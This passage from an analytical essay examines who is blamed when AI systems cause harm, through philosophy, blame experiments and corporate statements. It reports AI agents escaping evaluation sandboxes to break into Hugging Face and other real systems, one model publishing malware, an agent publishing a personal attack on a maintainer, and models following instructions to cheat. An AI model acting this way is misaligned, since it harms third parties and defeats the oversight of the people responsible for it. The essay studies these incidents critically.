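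- There is a culpability gap if nobody fairly deserves blame or punishment.
- There is a moral accountability gap if the doctor who followed the recommendation can't explain it to the patient.
- There is a public accountability gap if citizens can't get an explanation from the institution.
- There is an active responsibility gap if the engineers and managers never saw it as their job to prevent such errors.

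Better explanations might help the doctor but would do little for engineers who think safety is someone else's job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise people who think nothing can close the gap, people who see no new problem, and people who expect a single technical or legal fix to solve everything. They propose designing the whole system, including its people and institutions, so that it responds to human reasons and its acts trace back to someone who understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

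Their distinctions weaken many autonomy claims, because an excuse for one gap does not excuse the others. A company may be right that none of its staff deserves punishment for what an agent did. It can still tell a regulator how it trained the agent, what it tested and why it gave the agent those permissions. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a forum can ask for all of this before deciding whether anyone is to blame.

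### Gaps that people might want

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. When a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, whoever chooses will do something terrible to one of them. People can pretend the choice is easy, accept the burden, or hand the choice to someone else. Danaher thinks handing some of these choices to machines could spare people guilt and blame that do little good.

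If Albright is right about why Kentucky's judges followed the state's recommendation, it relieved them of some of the blame for their decisions. Fear of blame can make an official too cautious, and that caution can harm the person whose case is being decided.

Danaher's argument is convincing for choices where every option is seriously wrong, but most decisions that institutions hand to software aren't like that. A lender that refuses a loan, for example, is protecting its money. An institution that wants to avoid blame also has a motive to describe its ordinary choices as tragic. Even when a machine allocates ventilators, someone has to decide that it will and by what rule, and a hospital can defend those decisions in public before any patient arrives.

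In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that includes judging character, asking for reasons and imposing consequences. People already adapt it to children, animals and organisations, and he thinks they can extend some of it to machines. If a robot behaves badly, they can object and correct its future behaviour.

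Tigard is right that Matthias treats responsibility as all or nothing. But a customer who objects to an agent's behaviour generally can't retrain it, while the company can. If she directs her complaint only at the machine, the company may never have to explain itself, so Tigard's flexible practice still needs a human or an organisation to answer her.

### Hiding the people

A company can obscure its responsibility even where there is no real gap in responsibility. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this wrong *agency laundering* in a 2019 paper. Someone who is responsible for a result gives part of the work to a technology or process, then lets it block other people from demanding an account. One of their cases is the algorithmic rating of schoolteachers. In Houston, the school district used scores from a private supplier that kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor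 the district could check them. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial.

In Houston, the laundering relied on a claim of objectivity, since the district presented the scores as a neutral measure of teaching. Rubel, Castro and Pham's definition covers claims of autonomy equally well, because it requires only that the technology obscure who is responsible. A company can therefore launder responsibility without lying. "The agent chose to delete the files" may be accurate, but it becomes laundering when the company offers it instead of explaining why the agent was able to delete them.

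In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for talking about an AI system as if it had no designers, owners or users. In a later paper they apply their view to Volkswagen, whose engine software detected emissions tests and made the cars run cleaner until the test was over. The software contributed to the fraud, since no engineer could have adjusted millions of engines by hand, but the intentions were human. Nobody at Volkswagen could plausibly say that the software was solely responsible. The head of its American business instead told Congress that "a couple of software engineers" were behind it. Naming people is therefore not enough to hold a company accountable if the company chooses whom to name.

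In 2018, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the phrase "moral outsourcing" to describe blaming technology for decisions that people make. On the podcast Future Around & Find Out, she objects to saying that AI caused layoffs or denied someone medical cover, because "AI isn't doing anything". She warns in a 2026 op-ed that treating AI as a conscious being could help companies escape responsibility for harmful products (Japanese edition: MIT Technology Review, *論説：AIの「意識」論争は何を隠しているか*, roughly "What is the debate over AI 'consciousness' hiding?"). A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) has a similar fear about legal personhood for AI and calls the danger "responsibility laundering".

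Chowdhury's point is strongest for layoffs, where a manager reads a forecast and signs the letters. It is weaker for an agent that deletes a database against instructions, because an accurate description of that case has to include both the agent's act and the company's choices. "Replit wiped the database" is more useful than "AI wiped the database" to someone who wants to know where to complain, but an investigator also needs to know that the agent ignored an instruction, which is the defect the company has to fix.

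Companies sometimes claim responsibility for an AI system's design choices when it suits them. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) contrasts two statements by Elon Musk's company xAI about its chatbot Grok. After Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, xAI attributed the posts to a code update independent of the model, and an apology appeared under Grok's own name. In a lawsuit in Colorado the next spring, the company argued that every choice in building Grok was an expressive act. Both statements could be true, because a company can express itself through a product without intending everything the product writes. But it is hard to see why the designers' choices should count when the company wants protection for Grok's output and be ignored when that output requires an apology.

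### Agency as something people grant

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give one another, and that it depends on being answerable. They reject the assumption, made by most of the writers above, that an AI system either has the relevant kind of agency or lacks it. They checked six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included control over behaviour and the ability to direct it towards a goal, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability, in his case an obligation such as returning a favour.

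On this view, a company that persuades the public to see its model as an agent has a real effect on accountability, because people may start directing their complaints at the model. Timaite and Castelle point out that companies could profit from this when their products fail. They would prefer governments to grant agent status deliberately and with conditions, much as California has granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars.

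Their account explains why autonomy claims are worth making, but they go too far when they call it nonsensical to say that AI agency is increasing. Agency in the engineering sense, meaning how long a system can work without instructions, can be measured regardless of what anybody thinks of the system. A regulator needs that measurement to decide which agents to license.

Nguyen and colleagues take the opposite worry furthest, arguing that some arrangements of people, machines and institutions make it impossible to hold anyone accountable, however hard people try. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability". They drew on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that produce it, and turned each condition into a question for auditors. The conditions include long supply chains, trade secrecy, and formal responsibility without the power to intervene.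 They then tried the questions on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets anyone run an AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions.

Their main evidence is an incident in early 2026. An OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had its own accounts and blog, and presented itself as "a scientific coding specialist". Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its blog. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it. The agent posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects, which suggests that reproaching a machine, as Tigard proposes, may achieve little when its operator is absent.

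Nguyen and colleagues found no one arguing that the system was too complex to govern, which was one of the three conditions. Accountability broke down without the operator or OpenClaw's developers needing to claim that the agent was autonomous, because the agent was the only party anyone could see. OpenClaw's standard template had encouraged this with the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone."

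The count of 17 means less than it seems to, because several of the questions, such as whether the AI system is a legal person or can experience consequences, would get the answer "no" for any AI system, however responsibly its owner behaved. Nguyen and colleagues use "regardless of effort" to mean effort within an existing arrangement, and they accept that new rules or incentives would change most of their conditions. They say that only holding the machine itself accountable is impossible in principle, and that even then the law can assign liability to a human. In the matplotlib case, a rule requiring someone to register as an agent's operator before it could publish anything would have given Shambaugh a person to complain to on the first day.

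## Experiments on how people divide blame between humans and AI

Scott Shambaugh could estimate how many commenters sided with the matplotlib agent, but he could not tell what had persuaded them. Psychologists study such questions with vignettes, short stories in which an AI system causes harm. They change one detail for some readers, such as whether the AI has a name, and compare how much each group blames the AI and the people involved.

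How researchers ask about blame matters a lot. Some have participants rate each party separately, for example from 0 to 100, so they can blame both the AI and its maker heavily. Others have participants divide 100 points among the parties. An autonomy claim helps a company only if blame for the AI replaces blame for the company. With a fixed total, any increase in blame for the AI must reduce blame for someone else, even if participants would have blamed everyone.

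### Tools, agents and minds

In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with a machine learning system for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The auction house advertised it as "not the product of a human mind", although a Paris art collective called Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the image. Obvious had apparently used lightly adapted code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer who got none of the money.

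Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested whether people assign credit differently when an AI is described as an artist rather than as an artist's tool. When the AI was described as an artist, online participants held it more responsible and the human artist less. They also held the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. Judging from the reported statistics, the study had about 320 participants and the differences were fairly small, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The results were similar whether the story ended well or badly, and when participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines.

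The agent version therefore shifted blame toward the system's builder and away from the person using it. This suggests that developers may not escape blame by calling their products agents. But the AI in that version also acted more independently, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the behaviour.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. One of her scenarios was based on a case at Stanford Medical Center, where only seven of more than 1,300 resident doctors got a place in the first round of Covid-19 vaccinations and the leadership blamed "very complex algorithms". Some of the 163 participants read that the vaccine software was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking, had a dog and loved Star Wars. They blamed the AI more than participants who read a plain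 description did (3.0 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale). Blame for the company was also slightly higher in the Tay version (6.0 against 5.6), though that difference could easily be chance.

In another of Joo's experiments, 101 people divided 100 points of responsibility after an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar, its average share rose from 5.8 to 10.2 points, and the company's fell from 29.5 to 23.2. The company still got more than twice as much blame as Tony. Joo warns that companies might use AI as a scapegoat, but her evidence for this is weak because she used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-sided tests would give p-values of nearly 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce gaps this large about one time in eleven.

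Earlier experiments with robots found similar effects on blame for the machine. In one, described in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. In another, people gave a robot more of the blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had contributed nothing to the result. Human-like wording and behaviour seem to increase blame for a machine, but these experiments provide much weaker evidence that they reduce blame for the company that made it.

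### When the AI chooses how to do harm

In the experiment in Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, about 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions of a story. In it, a man called Henry Brown is using a popular AI system, which hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately from 0 to 100.

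When Brown told the AI to hack the bank, people gave him an average of 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When he only asked it to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose to hack, his blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. In the last version, Brown only told the AI about his political ambitions, and it chose the goal as well. The ratings hardly moved (49 and 73), which is odd because Brown had asked for nothing, but the story gave people no other human to blame.

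In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. The AI asked Brown to generate money, and he decided on his own to hack the bank. He got 94 points, 20 more than the AI had for the same decision. The AI got 26 for its vague request, about half what Brown had for his. People blamed the AI, but they judged a human in the same position more harshly.

The researchers then added the AI's developer. In this version, the developer had skipped security tests that experts said could have caught the problem, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked. About 80 new participants gave the developer 82 points of blame, the AI 68 and Brown 36. In the version without a developer, the AI had received 74 and Brown 50. The drop in the AI's blame was too small to rule out chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes only how people judge the other humans.

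Their data don't fully support that conclusion. They compared separately recruited groups who read somewhat different stories, and the fall in Brown's blame was only just significant (p = 0.044). They found no reliable effect when they tested directly whether adding the developer changed the gap in blame between Brown and the AI. The developer in the story was also careless, so the result doesn't show how much people would blame a careful one.

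Another of their experiments suggests that the extra party doesn't have to be human. Carro and Lagnado told about 80 participants that the AI had two components, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The story had no developer, yet Brown's blame dropped to 28 points, lower than in the version with a developer. The language model got 70 points and the tool 79. Naming more of the AI's components may shift blame away from the user, even though participants were free to blame everyone equally.

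These experiments support the claim that people still blame humans when an AI acts alone, if "humans" includes the developer. People blamed Brown clearly less than the AI whenever the AI chose the means. Carro and Lagnado also think their findings go against the idea of a responsibility gap. But Matthias argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some acts of a learning machine, and people can blame a developer unfairly.

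### Hiding behind a machine

People might blame an organisation less for a machine's decision than for an employee's. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies of sexist hiring decisions, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. More than 3,900 people in Canada, Norway and the United States took part, according to the blog post *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated against women than when a person had, and they were less likely to find the company legally liable. The explanation in the researchers' manuscript is that people don't think a machine has a motive to be prejudiced.

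Bigman and colleagues also found a drawback for the company, which got less praise when an algorithm, rather than its employees, reduced gender inequality. Outrage rose when participants learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm, presumably because participants could again see people with a motive behind the outcome.

However, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found the opposite about motives. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories is unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps some people see an algorithm as a summary of many people's prejudices, but that is a guess. The evidence so far does not justify assuming that discrimination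 always looks innocent when a machine does it.

Most of these studies ask for opinions, but Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, used real money with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved logic puzzles, then chose whether to let their own answers or a delegate's determine another participant's payment. For some the delegate was another person, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose payment was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to four euros.

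After a failure, people who had relied on their own work got an average bonus of 8.5 units, while those who had delegated to the algorithm got 13.0, a difference of about 44 cents (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person gave no such advantage (7.3 against 8.3 units). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment.

The study is better designed than most, but the evidence for that conclusion is thin. A significant result for machines and a non-significant one for people don't show that the two differ, and the researchers report no direct test. People who delegated to the algorithm also got 3.2 units more after a success, nearly as much as the 4.4 units more they got after a failure. The difference after a success wasn't significant, but it raises the possibility that participants simply approved of using the algorithm. The decision-makers don't seem to have expected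 any leniency either. Of those who could delegate to a machine, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, and the difference could be due to chance.

Using an algorithm protects public officials from blame even less. About 2,800 Americans read about a judge who put a repeat drunk driver on probation, after which the man killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Readers blamed the judge slightly more, by about 9% of the scale, when the judge had followed an algorithm's advice than when the judge had decided alone. Ignoring an algorithm that had recommended jail raised blame by about 6%, and advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from an algorithm. When the researchers repeated the comparison with about 1,400 more people, the effects were smaller and could have been chance, but the algorithm again didn't reduce blame for the judge.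 Readers also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result, and many thought judges should use their own judgement.

This seems to conflict with Albright's theory that a recommendation to release made Kentucky judges less afraid of blame. Both could be right if judges misread the public, or if they worry more about a local reporter or an election opponent than about the average voter. Kentucky's recommendation also came from the legislature, which has more authority than software.

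An algorithm does seem to reduce the blame on an official whose decision looks biased. In stories about courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare, people held a biased decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed to the decision, much as they did if a human adviser had. This may differ from the drunk-driving case because advice offers an innocent explanation when people suspect prejudice. In the drunk-driving case, nobody suspects the judge of wanting a pedestrian to die. People complain that the judge should have thought harder, and following advice makes that complaint more plausible.

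In experiments with cars, whom people blame depends heavily on whether anyone is behind the wheel. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found in two studies that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, even in situations that might be harder for the vehicle. But when a car drives itself only part of the time, people tend to blame the human. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blamed drivers even for crashes they couldn't reasonably have avoided, since it is hard to take over immediately when the automation fails. This makes the driver a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

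### Why the results conflict

Some of these results look contradictory until they are side by side.

| Experiment | Change in the story | Blame on the AI | Blame on people | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | AI is an agent, not a tool | Higher | Artist lower, technologist higher | Separate ratings |
| Joo, Tay | AI has a personality | Higher | No clear change | Separate ratings |
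| Joo, Tony | AI has a personality | Higher | Company lower | 100 points to divide |
| Carro and Lagnado | AI chooses the means | Higher | User lower | Separate ratings |
| Carro and Lagnado | Careless developer appears | No clear change | User lower | Separate ratings |
| Feier and colleagues | Algorithm, not the person, does the work | Not measured | Delegator treated better after failure | Money |
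| Surveys about a judge | Judge follows an algorithm | Some blame | Judge no lower | Separate ratings |

The way blame was measured explains the difference between the Tay and Tony cases. In Tony's case, participants could give the AI more points only by giving others fewer, and the company had one of the largest shares. The protesters at Stanford, however, could blame both the algorithm and the leadership. They chanted "Algorithm sucks" while some carried signs about the leadership that read "We don't trust them".

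Participants rated Brown separately, so dividing a fixed total of blame can't explain why his share fell. But he did have less control. He had ordered the hacking in one version and hadn't even suggested it in the next. The judge was free to reject the algorithm's advice, so following it was no excuse. Drivers of partly automated cars are supposed to be in control, and people seem to judge them by that expectation even when no human could react in time.

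Blame also depends on who else is in the story. People judged Brown more favorably when the developer was careless, and judged the artist more favorably when they paid more attention to the technologist. With a driverless car, people can blame only the car or its maker.

If this is right, an autonomy claim should help the user of an AI system more than its developer. A user can say that she never chose the harmful act and point to the company that built the system. The developer has nobody comparable to point to, except perhaps a careless user, and readers who learn about its choices blame it heavily. A deployer is somewhere in between, because it can point to the algorithm, as the companies in Bigman's studies benefited from doing, but it also chose the system and may have set its permissions. The main evidence that a developer can benefit too is Joo's result with Tony, which is weak evidence.

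Blame for machines may also have different causes from blame for people. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that people blamed designers and users more when they thought an AI system's decision was unfair or harmful. Those judgments had little or no effect on how much people blamed the AI, which depended on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Someone who thinks it does can blame the AI without blaming its designers any less.

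Recent studies of AI systems disagree about who gets more blame. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2025 study in which people held AI systems more responsible than their users in everyday collaboration, and another 2025 study in which people blamed humans and AI about equally in a mental health setting. The answer may also vary by country. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. British participants blamed a user more for harmful content produced with a language model than for harmful content produced without one. In general, people gave a user more credit for good content if the model had been trained on the user's own earlier work, but they didn't assign more blame for bad content.

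### Cheating through vague instructions

If vague instructions reduce blame, they may also tempt people to behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the numbers, earning one cent per point. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

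Among the 597 participants in the first study, about 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The others had a machine report for them. About 75% of those who specified the number it should report for each roll were honest, compared with about 50% of those who chose examples to train it on, some honest and some not. The last group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. A second study let 801 people choose whether to report for themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study.

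Köbis and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to admit to herself that she is cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. But the main results held when the researchers looked at how much participants overstated the rolls, so the dial's design is unlikely to explain everything.

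How often people ask for cheating seems to depend more on how vague their instructions can be than on whether a machine receives them. When 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people. In a similar game about tax, participants wanted machines to declare 83% of their income and people to declare 85%. Human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of them in the dice game and 60% in the tax game. Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current ones may well refuse more often. The most effective way to reduce the models' cheating was to explicitly forbid misreporting at the end of the user's instructions.

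These results fit with those for Henry Brown, who got 87 points of blame for ordering a crime and 50 for asking an AI to make money quickly. If people are more willing to cheat through vague goals and others blame them less for it, a manager who tells an agent to raise profits has two reasons not to ask how it does so. No experiment here tested both effects on the same people, and stakes of a few cents are a poor proxy for a manager's bonus. Still, a forum looking into what an agent did should find out how precise its instructions were.

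Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants were about as generous whether a partner had chosen to let a language model decide or the model had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found more cooperation when people delegated in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough. Neither study gave people a dial that let them take more money without saying how, so the results don't contradict Köbis and colleagues.

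People may also become less careful without meaning to. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports that the more drivers trusted a self-driving system, the less likely they were to stay alert enough to take over. The drivers generally said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of being in charge had no significant effect on whether they intended to retake control.

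### From surveys to courts

The Zonda vignette begins "Investigations confirmed" and states that the AI decided "autonomously" to hack the bank. Participants have to accept this as true. When a company says the same thing after a real incident, people can doubt it, and a rival, a journalist or a former employee may contradict it. These vignettes therefore test how people react to an AI that did act on its own, not whether they believe a company that says so.

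Courts and regulators also work differently from survey participants. A court hears both sides, can order a company to hand over its records, and has to apply the law even when the law conflicts with the judges' intuitions. In *Norris*, the Supreme Court didn't need to decide whether Arizona or its pension companies deserved more blame. A regulator can question a developer that the public has forgiven. A score of 36 out of 100 doesn't mean that participants would let Brown go free or refuse his victims compensation. In the surveys about the judge, even a statistically significant rise in blame made no difference to whether people would vote for that judge.

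Public opinion can still affect what forums do. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense, and jurors rely on their own. Anger also influences which cases get attention. New York's regulator investigated Apple Card after a customer with a large following complained in public. If people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, as Bigman and colleagues found, fewer cases involving algorithms may reach a regulator.

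### Blame as a diagnostic signal

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) propose that institutions treat people's blame of AI as evidence of what has gone wrong. They accept that an AI system can't be morally responsible and that companies can use it as a scapegoat. They sort blame into three types. When people say they don't know how a system works, which Killoran and Park call ignorance, the system probably needs to be more transparent. When people complain that the system overruled them, they have lost control, and the institution should give some authority back to humans. When people condemn the system for doing something they think is unacceptable, the institution should review the standards that govern its use.

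Killoran and Park's main example is a 2023 lawsuit in which the families of deceased patients alleged that nH Predict, an algorithm used by the American health insurer UnitedHealth, had denied care that doctors had approved. The families said the company knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. Killoran and Park would treat complaints about such a tool as clues to which designers, managers and officials to question.

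This is a sensible way to read complaints, but Killoran and Park haven't tested whether each type of blame indicates the failure they match it with. The experiments give some reason for doubt. Lima and colleagues found that an AI system's ability to explain its decisions made no difference to how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. An institution that added explanations in response to angry complaints might therefore see no fall in blame, and couldn't use the level of blame to tell whether the explanations had helped.

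Complaints are also a poor measure of harm. If the families are right about the appeals, more than 99% of UnitedHealth's patients gave the company no feedback to learn from. An insurer also has little reason to look for evidence against its own software. A regulator could require it to record complaints about automated decisions and to check a random sample of the denials that patients never complained about.

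## How AI developers and safety researchers describe models that misbehave

Participants in the Zonda experiment had to accept that the AI had chosen to hack the bank. In a similar real incident in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had built the models, set the test and kept most of the records, so the public relied heavily on its account of what the models had done.

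### Misaligned, scheming and rogue

Much of the vocabulary for models that misbehave comes from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers or users intended. A common form is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the test's designers did not want. Scheming is a narrower term than misalignment, and means that a model pursues an aim its developers did not intend and hides this from them, for example by pretending to be less capable than it is.

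"Rogue" has no settled meaning. Journalists apply it to almost any AI system that does damage. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, reserves it for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

Words like "misalignment" place the cause of a failure inside the model. "Misuse" places it with the user, and "misconfiguration" with whoever set up the system. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files. An investigator who suspects misuse will read the customer's instructions, and one who suspects misconfiguration will check the agent's permissions. One who suspects misalignment will examine how the developer trained the model, but usually only the developer has those records. A single accident can have all three causes, as when a careless customer gives a badly trained agent too many permissions.

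Alignment researchers take for granted that even when the cause of a model's behaviour is inside the model, it came from training the developer designed. Other people may hear "misaligned" as describing the machine's character, just as they may hear "autonomous" in the moral sense when an engineer means something more modest.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using 898 puzzles called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. During the tests, models left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for answers. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its models were probably responsible and announced this the next day.

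In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and disclosed that it had deliberately left some safeguards off. It didn't call the models rogue there, but newspapers did. The writer Eryk Salvaggio collected some of the headlines in Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere*. The New York Times attributed the word to OpenAI in its headline, "OpenAI says its models went rogue and attacked a digital library".

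OpenAI's longer statement of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The second phrase is close to a pure autonomy claim, but the rest of the statement is more mixed. The ten extracts below are sorted by grammatical subject.

| Words from the statement | Subject |
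|---|---|
| "OpenAI models circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet" | The models |
| "the agents discovered ways to exploit our research infrastructure" | The models |
| "the agents rarely 'gave up' on their evaluation tasks" | The models |
| "we did not enable the same level of safeguards" | The company |
| "we restarted cybersecurity evaluations" | The company |
| "an internal team observed an agent engaging in message board activity" | The company |
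| "These protections were not applied in the evaluation environment" | Nobody |
| "These monitors did not run on the evaluations" | Nobody |
| "some early signals identified in our report should have triggered an earlier response" | Nobody |
| "this incident should never have occurred" | Nobody |

Ten selected extracts can't show how common each kind of sentence is. OpenAI sometimes admitted its own part in the first person, which a company determined to blame the machine would be unlikely to do. But when a precaution was missing, the grammatical subject was sometimes the precaution itself. For example, "these monitors did not run" leaves open who kept them off and whether anyone had considered using them.

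The sentence about early signals exists in two versions, published the same day. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. The other version uses "should", which admits a fault rather than only a possibility.

Nobody seems to have told the models to attack Hugging Face, so "no human directed" is probably accurate. But OpenAI's other admissions show how much people did decide. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the intrusion. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

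Staff had seen warning signs too. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led on-call staff to the ExploitGym evaluation and its message board, and they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. That advice appears in the technical report but not in the shorter statement, whose timeline skips from 26 June to 4 July. OpenAI adds that the leaders who handled the next alert, on 5 July, didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. This is an ordinary case of the problem of many hands, with the knowledge in one part of the company and the authority in another.

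OpenAI's statement therefore discloses more of the company's choices than the phrase "no human directed" might suggest, but it explains them less well. OpenAI says it left safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. That doesn't explain why it left the monitors off, since software that only reads a model's reasoning would not obviously have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI also doesn't say what the team in May did with its discovery. Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor to justify its conduct as well as describe it, and OpenAI had done more describing than justifying.

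### Anthropic's change of mind

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, they did have access. Anthropic judged this closer to a "harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software around a model) than to an alignment failure. It promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

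In September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely, Anthropic largely withdrew that judgement. It still named the misconfiguration as a cause and thought that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But it now also found the models' behaviour misaligned in two ways. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence that it was on the real internet in whatever way let it continue. The other was recklessness, in which a model was willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

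The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository, from which 15 real systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic had concluded that it believed this. Researchers then reran the model from various points in the record, changing the evidence it saw each time. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude wrote.

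The September explanation, which attributed part of the cause to a "misaligned" model, was more damaging to Anthropic than the July one, although the July explanation can look more responsible because it blamed a human mistake. A company can correct a misconfigured test without changing its product, but customers may be using a misaligned model. The new finding raised questions about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 and why its checks before release had, as Anthropic admitted, not warned of anything so serious. A company that only wanted to protect its product would have kept to "misconfigured", much as Amazon preferred "user error" after the Kiro outage.

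However, the September assessment doesn't trace the behaviour to anyone's decision. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It also considered the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude isn't instructed to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic's July post mentions a "blameless postmortem culture", which suggests an innocent reason for sentences without a human subject. Many engineers investigate failures without naming culprits, so that colleagues will report their mistakes honestly. The custom makes sense inside a company, but an outside forum needs to know at least which office approved the test and on what grounds.

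### The quarrel over "civilizations"

OpenAI had also let in outside investigators from two nonprofits, METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. Within days the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story from both reports in a blog post, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*.

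Patel wrote of "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" and a "conspiracy". He compared one agent that coordinated others to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. He used the phrase "brave comrades" for agents that had given up their own chance of a good score to find out how the grading worked.

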